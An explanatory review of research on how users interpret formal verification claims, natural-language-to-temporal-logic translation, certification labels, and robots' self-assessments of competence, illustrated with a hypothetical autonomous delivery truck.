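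Shorter explanations do not always help users either. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports a series of crowd-sourced studies of minimal counterexamples, which contain only what is needed to show the fault. These helped people in some cases and harmed them in others. Minimal cores may have the same problem, because a core can be logically sufficient and still leave out something the reader needs. In the hospital example, a user may need to know why the lounge matters, which a list of four instructions does not explain. Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist who studies how people use formal tools, wrote in the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London that designs appealing to experts may fail to help users and can even mislead them.

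### Language models as translators

Lignos and colleagues had to program the meaning of each kind of command by hand. Language models can translate a much wider range of sentences, but if one mistranslates an instruction, the software may build a controller that provably does the wrong thing.

Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were grammatically correct 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% also passed software checks that the formula could be satisfied and was not trivially true. But only 27.8% of all the translations meant the same as the intended formula, so at least two-thirds of those that passed every automatic check were wrong. The general-purpose models in the comparison got at most 15.4% right, but they were older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

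*LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding grammar rules and relevant examples raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning reached only about 40%.

A translator can also get the logic right but refer to the wrong objects. For example, a supervisor might ask for a delivery to the north gate, and the formula might correctly require that the truck eventually arrive but name the south gate. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier translator, NL2TL, on instructions for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. NL2TL got the logical structure right in 95% to 99% of cases, but its score fell to between 46% and 60% when each term also had to refer to the right thing in the system.

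How reliably a language model translates a requirement into temporal logic depends heavily on the requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, five times each. The models translated most requirements correctly on the first try more than 80% of the time, and some every time. They got the hardest one right only 17% of the time. Four of the six never translated it correctly in five attempts, and even when a model does succeed, repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct translation.

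Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in a report on a seminar about specifications, write that little is understood about how to check that a specification reflects what its user intended. Researchers can compare a translation from natural language into logic with a reference formula, but a user doesn't have one. Even researchers sometimes lack a formal way to compare the two. A good translation might use different names from the reference, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) used language models as judges and then checked their verdicts against an expert's.

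One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English so the user can compare it with the original instruction. If a language model does both translations, it could make the same mistake in each direction and return a sentence that matches the instruction even though the formula is wrong. Using fixed templates to translate back avoids this. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses such templates to build test material, for example by turning the operator G into "always … holds". Language models then rephrase the results, and people check a selection for faithfulness.

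A faithful template can still mislead. Suppose the supervisor tells the truck to stay in the depot until the rain stops. In the usual version of temporal logic, "A until B" also requires that B eventually happens, so the formula requires the rain to stop. The truck cannot guarantee that, so the software would report that the instruction is impossible. The template would translate the formula back into English as "the truck stays in the depot until the rain stops", which is what the supervisor wrote. Siu and colleagues' participants also had English versions of their formulas, and did no better with them.

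Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose between several specifications, with examples of what each allows. A language model could supply the candidates, and a checker could look for a run that satisfies one and violates another. For the truck, one candidate would use the usual "until" and the other a weaker version that does not require the rain to stop. Only the weaker one allows a run in which it rains forever and the truck never leaves the depot. The software could ask the supervisor whether the truck would have obeyed the instruction in that case, and the supervisor could answer without reading either formula.

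## What people conclude when told a system is proved or certified

Most people who depend on a verified system see only a badge or a word such as "proved" or "certified", and have to decide for themselves what it covers. *Over-attribution* means reading a guarantee as covering more than it does. Suppose the truck's display reads "Formally verified", and the proof shows only that the speed monitor always brakes in time for a stationary obstacle. A supervisor might conclude that the truck will also avoid a cyclist who swerves in front of it, or that it will get through in the rain, but the proof supports neither conclusion.

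### The password manager study

*Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examines how ordinary people respond to formal verification. Because the study is about password managers, its results may not carry over to robots.

They began with a pilot study of 15 people from their own circle, who did everyday tasks in a password manager called Bitwarden. Ten of the 15 used a version with a green icon beside features such as the password vault and the password generator, along with short explanations of formal verification. (No feature in this prototype was in fact verified. The team told participants that some verified features were "not fully implemented".)

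Six of the ten participants correctly named the generator and the storage as the parts marked as verified. Three thought the whole password manager was verified, and one couldn't say. One participant explained, "I saw the icon in several places". When asked what the icon meant, five participants mentioned formal verification and the other five talked about security in general, for example that their passwords were safe. The icon's colour may have encouraged this, since the designers chose green for its association with safety. With only ten participants, the true share of people who would think the whole password manager was verified could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

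In the main study, 200 people with an average age of 26 answered an online survey about what would make them more willing to use a password manager. The survey avoided the term "formal verification" and described the product as "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". It also listed six other reasons to use the product.

| The password manager is… | Agreed it would make them more willing |
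|---|---|
| Easy for beginners to use | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Supplied with support materials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers made up the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would endorse something merely because it sounded good, and more than three-quarters did. Mathematical correctness scored ten points higher, at 86.5%, but people liked everything on the list, and most pairwise comparisons showed no significant difference. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 86.5% is a response to proof and how much to pleasant wording.

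In giving their reasons, sixty-seven participants mentioned mathematics itself, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security. *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies* (Carreira, 2026), a thesis proposal, treats these answers as over-attribution, because a proof about some components does not make the whole product secure. For example, a proof that generated passwords always have the requested length would not stop anyone from stealing them.

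The survey's wording was partly to blame. Participants read that all of the product's features were as trustworthy as a proof, so anyone who concluded that the whole product was safe had taken the sentence literally. Earlier research on password managers had verified only the algorithm that generates the passwords.

Respondents then read descriptions of several failures and said whether each would make them stop using the product. Almost everyone (96%) would leave if the vault exposed their passwords, and 92.5% if the generator produced predictable ones. Only 54.5% would leave if the generator ignored their instructions, such as a request to include two numbers. Carreira and colleagues conclude that users value the guarantees that verification can provide. The answers show which failures people fear most, which could help a developer decide what to verify first, but they don't show that people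 would prefer a proof to, say, thorough testing by a company they know.

The survey recorded what people said they would do, but it did not measure reliance because nobody had to entrust a password to anything. Every participant saw the mathematical description, so there was no control group to compare them with. The thesis proposal states that the description "significantly increases willingness to adopt", which a survey of this design cannot establish.

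### What labels do in experiments

Experiments that show a label to only some participants have found much weaker effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined that they had inherited money and were investing it through an online bank. One group had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf, and was told nothing more about it. A second group was told that a reliable agency had certified the robo-advisor's processes as unbiased. A third was told that formal verification had proved the robo-advisor would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human advisor.

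The type of advisor had almost no effect on trust or on most of the other outcomes. The exception was how well people felt they understood their advisor. The median investment was 30% higher with the verified robo-advisor, but Tausch and colleagues describe this as only a descriptive difference. (Their abstract gives medians of €65,000 and €50,000 out of a stake of €10,000, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint.)

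Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. The proof established only that the advisor would respect their preferences, and an investment can do that and still lose money. So people who lost trust in the verified advisor may have been judging it on the investment's outcome, which the proof didn't cover. The truck's supervisor could make the same mistake after a single failed delivery.

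Other research on labels is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which certification labels for AI had no effect on trust, and a 2016 study in which seals on shopping websites increased it. One proposed explanation is that a label increases trust only when people would otherwise find the product fairly untrustworthy.

When Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues published *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019), a "verified" badge on Twitter confirmed who owned an account but did not show that the owner's posts were true. The paper tested whether people confused the two. In the larger of its two experiments, each of 2,041 people saw one tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about coffee, from an unfamiliar account. Some tweets had the badge, some had the words "Verified account", and some had neither.

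Of the people who saw either label, 53.4% said the tweet made them more likely to act on it, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no label. The difference was not statistically significant, and an earlier experiment with 748 people also found no effect. Only 57% of participants in the larger experiment correctly recalled whether they had seen a label, but inattention doesn't explain the lack of effect, because noticing the label made no difference to the result. Most people said they had judged the tweet by its content.

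Earlier research had found that people rated the badge as important when asked about it directly. Vaidya and colleagues saw a similar shift in their experiment. When they first asked people to explain their decisions, 1.4% mentioned the label, compared with 45.4% after the researchers had drawn attention to it. Asking people whether a label matters can therefore exaggerate its effect on them, and the password manager survey asked this kind of question.

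These results don't rule out over-attribution, because people can both misunderstand a label and ignore it. The misunderstanding starts to matter when they have little other evidence. Most people can judge whether a restaurant review sounds plausible, but few can inspect a password vault or a truck's braking software.

People may use a "verified" mark more sensibly when they can see what the mark covers. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates a student's written proof into Lean and checks it. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence grew as they checked that each translated step matched what they had meant. A supervisor can't check a truck's proof step by step, but could compare a one-sentence statement of what the proof covers with the day's job.

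### Explaining what a guarantee leaves out

The best evidence on whether people understand the limits of a technical guarantee comes from secure hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Like many proofs, it gives a strong but narrow guarantee. For example, it can stop malicious software elsewhere on the computer from reading medical records, but it can't stop a researcher with permission to read them from selling them.

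McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested written explanations of this technology in two surveys of 966 people in total. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would collect their personal data and use the technology to protect it. In the first survey, 469 people each read one of twelve short explanations and answered ten true-or-false questions. Carreira's thesis proposal also describes the work.

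They correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about what the technology protects, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. (The match with the 86.5% in the password manager survey is a coincidence.) For example, 87.2% knew that the research or development team could access the data, but only 57.2% realised that the same people could steal it for their own gain.

McCall and colleagues give two possible reasons for this gap. People may find limits harder to grasp than protections, or they may have found the answers about protections in the text and had to work out the limits themselves. The twelve explanations described what the hardware does, and some named a threat it prevents, but none included a statement of what it fails to prevent. If the second reason is right, stating the limits outright might close much of the gap.

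Explanations in plain language helped people recognise who could access the data, and naming malicious software as a threat helped them answer the question about it. But better understanding did not make people more willing to take part in the study or buy the device. Whichever explanation they read, about a fifth said they were definitely willing and about half said they might be.

In the second survey, some people also received answers to frequently asked questions, such as how the technology works and how anyone can know that it is working correctly. This extra information helped with some questions about protections but made people less likely to answer some questions about limits correctly. More detail about a protection might make it seem broader than it is, so adding technical background may not correct over-attribution.

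Participants' questions suggest why their willingness didn't change. Many asked how long the researchers would keep their data, or what would stop staff from misusing it. The hardware can't resolve either concern. Some people also disliked the word "trusted" in the hardware's name, which they took as a sales pitch.

Carreira treats the unchanged willingness as a limit on what education can do for adoption, but it may be a good result for calibrated trust. Someone who fears that staff will sell their data has no reason to feel reassured on learning that the hardware doesn't prevent this. In contrast, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that greater transparency about such hardware made people more comfortable in a study of more than 800 non-experts. The study also found misconceptions about what the transparency meant, so some of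 the comfort may have been unjustified.

Carreira has proposed an experiment to test directly whether stating the scope of a proof makes people less likely to credit a system with more than was proved. Participants would read about a password manager, a messaging app, an AI financial assistant and a medical data service, with one of four levels of explanation. The right-hand column below shows how each level might read for the truck.

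| Level | What people learn | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The product is formally verified | "Formally verified" |
| Shallow | It is mathematically correct | "As trustworthy as a mathematical proof" |
| Moderate | Which parts are verified, and what the proof shows about them | "We have proved that the speed monitor brakes in time for stationary obstacles" |
| Detailed | The same, plus what the proof does not cover | "The proof does not cover moving obstacles, sign recognition or a faulty distance sensor" |

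The experiment would distinguish two mistakes. In a *component-scope error*, a person extends the guarantee to an unverified part of the system, such as the truck's sign recognition. In a *property-scope error*, a person overestimates what the guarantee covers for a verified part, for example by assuming that the speed monitor can deal with a swerving cyclist. The two mistakes call for different corrections, since a list of verified parts would help with the first but not the second.

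Carreira planned to collect the data in July and August 2026 and submit a paper in November or December. No results appear to have been published yet. If the detailed explanation reduces over-attribution but not people's willingness to use the product, companies will have little excuse for leaving it out. If it reduces both, companies will have a commercial reason to prefer the vague version.

### Whether users need to understand a certificate

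*Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) argues that verification without public understanding risks becoming "certification theatre", in which a system satisfies its formal requirements but leaves people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability unanswered. For example, even if an AI system for medical diagnosis has passed verification for accuracy and fairness, doctors may distrust it because they can't see how it reaches its diagnoses, and administrators may hesitate because nobody has settled who would be liable for a mistake.

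Salehi Fathabadi's remedy is to involve the people affected from the start. They would help decide what the system must do, challenge the assumptions behind the proof, and be told what the proof shows and under what conditions. This could catch a missing requirement early. A depot supervisor, for instance, would probably have asked for the delivery deadline that the engineer left out of the truck's specification.

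The position paper offers no data, and some of its examples show how difficult the approach would be. One formula requires every routing decision to come with a "comprehensible" explanation. A checker can apply that requirement only after somebody defines the word precisely, and no definition would guarantee that drivers understood the explanation. Asking people to review specifications is also risky, because even experts often misjudged them in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiment.

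There is also a good case for certificates that users need not understand. Few people could check a proof even with a good explanation, and most lack the time. Tausch and colleagues observe that explanations and training leave the user to judge the system, whereas a certificate lets the user benefit from someone else's work with little effort. McCall and colleagues likewise conclude that decisions about secure hardware are best left to experts. Airline passengers already depend on certification in this way, though very few could say what it involves.

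Relying on a certificate works only if the certifier is competent and honest and people can recognise one that is. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, liked the idea of a central body issuing the labels. But the name of an invented body, the Password Manager Security Group, would have impressed three-quarters of the people who read it, so a central body would need protection from imitators.

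Which argument is stronger depends on the decision. A regulator can decide once whether the truck may use public roads, and the supervisor can accept that decision without knowing how the regulator made it. But the supervisor decides every morning whether to send the truck out, and the regulator could not have known whether it would rain that day when issuing the certificate. For the daily decision, the supervisor needs to know at least the conditions in which the guarantee holds.

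### Product names as assurances

A product's name can also be a soft assurance, and it reaches people who never read the manual. Tesla sold driver assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". These features could steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver had to supervise them at all times.

In 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising for its driver-assistance features. A disclaimer on Tesla's website said that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that a misleading name is still misleading when a disclaimer contradicts it.

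In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's decision that both names were misleading. The judge concluded that a reasonable buyer would probably believe, wrongly, that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without the driver's constant attention. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any dealer suspension took effect.

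Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla sued the DMV that month to overturn the finding that its advertising had been misleading.

The case is a legal judgement about how a reasonable buyer would read the names, so it does not measure how much the names changed anyone's driving. Still, the DMV's view of disclaimers fits the evidence on secure hardware, where people remembered what they read in a short text but often failed to work out its limits. The word "Supervised" puts the most important limit where every buyer will see it, but buyers can't learn from it how often the system needs help or in what conditions.

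### What European law requires providers to disclose

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires written information about a system's limits. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, as well as some that serve as safety components in regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops such a system, or markets it under its own name, the *provider*. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer*. Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers clear instructions that cover:

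- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, the measures behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
- circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse;
- the arrangements for human oversight, including any that help people interpret the system's output.

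The provider must also disclose how robust the system is and how well it resists cyberattacks. None of this requires a formal proof. But a provider that had one could not meet these duties with the words "Formally verified" alone. For a system like the truck, it would have to give the 94% delivery rate and explain that rain reduces it to about 82%. (The truck itself would largely escape these duties, because the Act leaves motor vehicles mainly to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.)

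Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer, an organisation. The person who makes the daily decision may never read the instructions. The Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the dry-road condition to affect whether the truck goes out, a depot under these duties would still have to put it on the supervisor's display or teach it in training.

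## What a system can report about its own competence

The truck's chance of delivering changes from one morning to the next, even though the written instructions stay the same. The truck's software could estimate that chance before each trip and show it on the supervisor's display. *Machine self-confidence* is a system's computed estimate of its own ability to carry out a given task. In the first designs, experts set the confidence values by hand for each situation they could foresee. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder has since worked out how a system can calculate them from the models and plans it already uses. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this work and divides self-confidence into five factors, each covering something that could go wrong.

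| Factor | What it asks about the truck | How far the work has got |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of commands | Did the software turn the supervisor's order into the right goal? | No general method |
| Model validity | Do the modelled chances at each junction match the road? | Statistical tests proposed, one version tried on robots |
| Solver quality | Is the route planner good enough for this road network? | Formula, tested in simulation and with people |
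| Expected outcome | Will the trip probably turn out well enough? | Formula, tested in simulation and with people |
| Past performance | How have this truck and others done on similar jobs? | Ideas only |

Israelsen and Ahmed's survey counted two factors that had a formula, expected outcome and solver quality, and these are still the only two that the 2024 paper works out in detail. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with an athlete. Solver quality is like the athlete's ability, and expected outcome is like the athlete's view of how the game will end. The two can differ, because a very able athlete may know that the game is lost and a poor one may wrongly expect to win.

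### Scoring the expected outcome

To score the expected outcome, the system simulates the task many times and compares the results with the worst result the user would accept. Let *U* be the average amount by which the results exceed that minimum, counting any result below it as zero. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting any result above the minimum as zero. In its simplest version, the score is

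(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

The score runs from −1, when every result falls below the minimum, to 1, when none does. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a task with a minimum of 0 that ends in −5 or 25 with equal probability. Then *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

The truck gains 1 or loses 9, and the depot's minimum is also 0. On a dry road, *U* is 0.936 and *L* is about 0.57, so the score is 0.24. In rain, *U* is 0.817 and *L* is about 1.65, so the score is −0.34. Since *U* − *L* is the average result minus the minimum, the score is positive exactly when the average result of a dispatch is above the minimum. The supervisor could act on the sign of the score alone, provided that somebody has entered the gain and loss correctly.

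For tasks that either succeed or fail, the 2024 paper describes another version that compares only the likelihood of gains and losses, not their size. On the same scale, this version gives the truck 0.87 on a dry road and 0.63 in rain. A dispatch in rain loses 0.83 on average, even though 0.63 looks like a good score. This version therefore suits tasks in which a failure loses about as much as a success gains, which is not true of the depot's deliveries.

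The full version has weaknesses too. An even bet that wins 1.63 or loses 1 scores 0.24, the same as the truck, although most people would feel very differently about the two. Any task that is certain to beat the minimum scores 1, however small the gain. Too few simulations can also mislead, since if the software simulated only 100 dry trips, bad luck would produce a negative score about 5% of the time.

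### Scoring the planner

The truck's planner may return a decent route rather than the best one, because finding the best would take too long. The solver quality score compares this planner with a *trusted planner* that has much more time and computing power. Running the trusted planner every morning would be impractical, so engineers run it in advance on many practice tasks and train a model to predict how well the trusted planner would do on a new task. In the 2024 paper, two neural networks learned to do this from 341 randomly generated road networks.

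Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a planner's results, with the subscript *c* for the truck's own planner and *t* for the trusted one. The score uses the *Hellinger distance* *H*, which is 0 when the two sets of results have the same distribution and close to 1 when they hardly overlap. For bell-shaped distributions,

*H*² = 1 − √[2σ*c*σ*t* / (σ*c*² + σ*t*²)] × exp[−(μ*c* − μ*t*)² / 4(σ*c*² + σ*t*²)].

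A distance alone does not show which planner is better, or whether the difference is large by the standards of the job. The next step adds both:

*M* = ± *H* × √(|μ*c* − μ*t*| / *R*).

The sign is positive if the truck's own planner does better on average, and *R* is the range between the best and worst results in the practice tasks. Finally, the score is

2 / [1 + exp(−5*M*)].

A score of 1 means that the planners are equally good, a score near 0 that the truck's own is much worse, and a score near 2 that it is much better. (Both papers print *M*/5 where this formula has 5*M*. Dividing by 5 would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 for any *M* between −1 and 1, yet both papers describe the score as levelling off at about those values of *M*, so the printed version is probably a slip.)

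Suppose that the trusted planner keeps the truck on the main road, while the truck's own planner picks the side road at the third junction. The chance of delivery falls from 0.936 to 0.909, and the average profit falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The standard deviations are 2.44 and 2.87, and *R* is 10, because results run from −9 to 1. That makes *H* about 0.088, *M* about −0.015 and the score 0.96. A supervisor would probably read 0.96 as "nearly as good", but the side road loses three-quarters of the depot's average profit. The score changes little because it measures the difference against the spread and range of the results, and both are large compared with the profit. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when the truck has only two possible results. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the assumption can be questionable for deliveries.

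The score did detect larger differences in their simulations. A planner that looked nine moves ahead did well on a map of 13 junctions. On a map of 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead, and their scores were lower. Oddly, a planner that looked only one move ahead on the larger map scored 0.83, apparently better than those that looked between 4 and 19 ahead. The researchers suggest that the others looked far enough ahead to detect danger and wait, which lost them points.

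The two scores need to appear together. In another simulation, a good planner could have handled the map, but the planner in use had not finished its calculations, and every simulated trip ended badly. The expected outcome score was −1, which was correct for that plan. A supervisor who saw only that score might cancel the job as too difficult, even though the truck only needed more time to plan.

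### Confidence from the wrong model

Both scores come from simulations inside the system's own model. If the truck is still using its dry-road model when it rains, the display will show the same 0.24 as on a dry day. The supervisor might then send the truck out based on a score that is precise and up to date but wrong.

The model validity factor is supposed to detect this. Israelsen and colleagues propose testing how well records of real trips fit the model. Under the dry-road model, a truck has only about a 2% chance of failing three or more times in ten trips, so a truck with that record should report less confidence in its model. But the test needs a record, which a truck on its first delivery does not have. Even in steady rain, the truck would fail fewer than twice in ten trips on average, so the depot could lose a lot of money before the test detected the problem.

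Checking individual moves is quicker. The same paper describes robots that calculate how surprising their latest observations are under the model and reassess the expected outcome when the surprise is too high. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* applies this reassessment to deciding whether to let a robot drive itself or take manual control, for instance when searching for disaster survivors. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* extends the outcome score to an uncrewed aircraft with learned software and reports that the score reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission.

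It is even harder for a system to assess whether it has interpreted a command correctly. Researchers have methods for modeling what a person prefers, and a system could compare its goals with that model, but no method can yet establish that the model includes everything the person cares about. The truck's first specification had no deadline, so a self-confidence score calculated from it would not have accounted for one.

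Someone other than the system therefore has to check whether its confidence is justified. One measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. On wet days, a truck that always predicted 0.936 would average 0.164, and one that predicted the correct 0.817 would average 0.150. The gap is small, so the depot would need many wet trips to detect it. A good Brier score doesn't mean that a truck delivers reliably, since a truck that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect 0.

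### The dispatch experiment

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise an experiment on whether such scores help people. It involved 255 paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. In each of 40 delivery tasks, participants decided whether to dispatch an autonomous truck that had to cross a road network without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Some participants saw the expected outcome score, some the solver quality score, some both and some neither. The scores appeared as points on a rating scale.

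Participants faced stakes like the depot's. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they sent out a truck that the gang caught, and lost a little if they cancelled. The self-confidence reports had a strong positive effect on total scores, a weaker positive effect on trust ratings and a negligible effect on decision time. According to Israelsen and colleagues, people who saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups. Neither paper gives the size of the effects, so a depot could not use them to estimate what a self-confidence display would be worth.

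The 2024 paper interprets the small rise in trust as good calibration, on the grounds that the task was hard and reassurance alone would have raised trust more. That may be right, but an overall trust rating cannot establish it, because it does not show whether people trusted the truck more on easy maps than on hard ones. The higher scores are better evidence, because people could improve their scores only by sending the truck out at the right times.

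### When the report is wrong

The dispatch experiment compared robots that gave reports with robots that gave none. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, also tested robots whose reports were worthless. They asked 155 people to get a simulated robot across a cratered map. People could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself at any time. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings.

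Before some tasks, the display showed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants, the software chose the confidence rating by scoring 100 simulated runs. For others, it picked one of five ratings at random, from "very bad" to "very good". Some robots followed their plan, while others made a random move about half the time.

People lost fewer robots to craters and gave up on more tasks with accurate reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues call the overall effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their published test statistic and sample size imply a value of about 0.15, which most researchers would call small.

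Trust ratings rose slightly with accurate reports, but not significantly. How the robot drove had a much bigger effect, with people rating robots that followed their plan about one standard deviation higher than erratic ones for both reliability and capability. A report before the task therefore affected what people did but had little effect on their stated trust, which seems to have depended mainly on watching the robot.

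The researchers also counted how many moves the robot made on its own and how many the person made. People steered more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "fair" or better. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, because they could not see the craters ahead and had only the report to go on at the start. Showing "very good" for an incompetent robot could therefore do more harm than showing no report.

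Some people let the robot drive even after a poor report, which the researchers suggest could be a bias towards automation. The payment rules may also explain it. Each task started with 5 points, and each manual move took away 0.1, so steering the robot for 30 moves would leave 2. Letting the robot drive all the way would leave 5 if it arrived and nothing if it fell into a crater. Letting it drive is therefore the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 0.4, so it could have been sensible even with a robot that was bad but not hopeless.

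### Success rates and likely failures

Household robots raise the problem in a different form, because their owners will ask for tasks that nobody has tested. A *robot foundation model* is a model that lets a robot attempt a wide range of tasks on request. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people would want to know beforehand.

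The team recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly misreported what they had read. The other 101 judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Each task came with a different combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimate of its success rate, its estimate of how it would most likely fail, and the actual success rate and typical failure on a similar task. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The robot's estimates were actually results from published tests, so they were probably better than any robot's own estimates would be.

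| Information | Rated it useful | Made people more comfortable | Improved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimated success rate | 79% | Yes, if high | Yes |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% | Yes, if high | No |
| Robot's estimate of its likely failure | 63% | No | No |
| Typical failure on a similar task | 71% | No | No |

People given the estimated success rate predicted the result correctly 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so predicting success every time would have been right more often. The 61.9% figure may understate the participants' accuracy, though, because Sheidlower and colleagues never asked for a prediction. They inferred one from how confident people said they were, and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

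People also seemed to become fully confident too early. When they strongly agreed that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Failing about one time in four may be tolerable for soup cans, but for the depot's truck it would mean an average loss of 1.4 per trip.

Participants disagreed about whether to believe the robot's estimates. In written comments, 31 preferred real data from similar tasks and 30 preferred the estimates. Nineteen said the usefulness of real data depended on how similar the other task was. That worry is reasonable, because the team had trouble measuring similarity by computer and asked three colleagues to judge it instead.

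Failure descriptions are best for helping people prepare for a failure. The study did not measure that use, which may be why they look like the least useful information in the table. An owner who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can stand ready to catch one, or move the vase first. Asking people to predict whether the robot will succeed doesn't test that kind of preparation, and there is no reason to expect hearing about dropped vases to make anyone more comfortable. The team also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. The participants found all four kinds of information useful, and some brought up damage, including one who worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. A description of a likely failure should therefore include what the failure could break.

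### Robots that recognise their own failures

A robot can also report a failure after it happens, if the robot detects it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six picture puzzles with a robot arm. They made the robot fail in three of the puzzles by having it freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or close its gripper too loosely and carry on as if it were holding something.

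After a failure, the robot carried on without comment, said that something might have gone wrong, or said exactly what had gone wrong and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece. People trusted the robot more when it recognised a misplaced piece or a failed grasp than when it ignored one. Recognising a freeze made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work and had nothing left to fix.

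The vague admission had about the same effect on trust as the exact one, even though the exact one came with a repair. But the exact admission is more useful to a person deciding what to do next, because "I didn't fully close my gripper" identifies the fault, while "Something might have gone wrong" leaves the person to find it. Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence but not reliance, so they could not detect that advantage. Both admissions also included an apology, which may have accounted for part of the effect. The robot never admitted to a failure that had not occurred. If a truck repeatedly reported faults it didn't have, its supervisor would probably start ignoring its reports of real ones.

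### Numbers, words, colour and movement

These experiments cannot establish whether a number, a word, a colour or a movement works best, because none of them gave people the same estimate in all four forms. They do show some of the information each form loses. Conlon and colleagues divided the outcome score into five bands and labelled each with a word. With the depot's stakes, the bands correspond to the following chances of delivery.

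| Word on the display | Outcome score | Truck's chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below 56% |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 56% to 84% |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 84% to 94% |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 94% to 98% |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 98% |

The depot's 90% threshold falls in the middle of "fair", so the word doesn't help the supervisor in the cases where help is most needed. The truck on a dry road scores 0.24, which counts as "fair". The experiment's instructions explained "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but this truck delivers 94 times in 100. A designer who uses words should put a boundary where the decision changes, for example with "send" above a score of 0 and "keep in" below it. The number could appear beside the word for supervisors who have information that isn't in the model.

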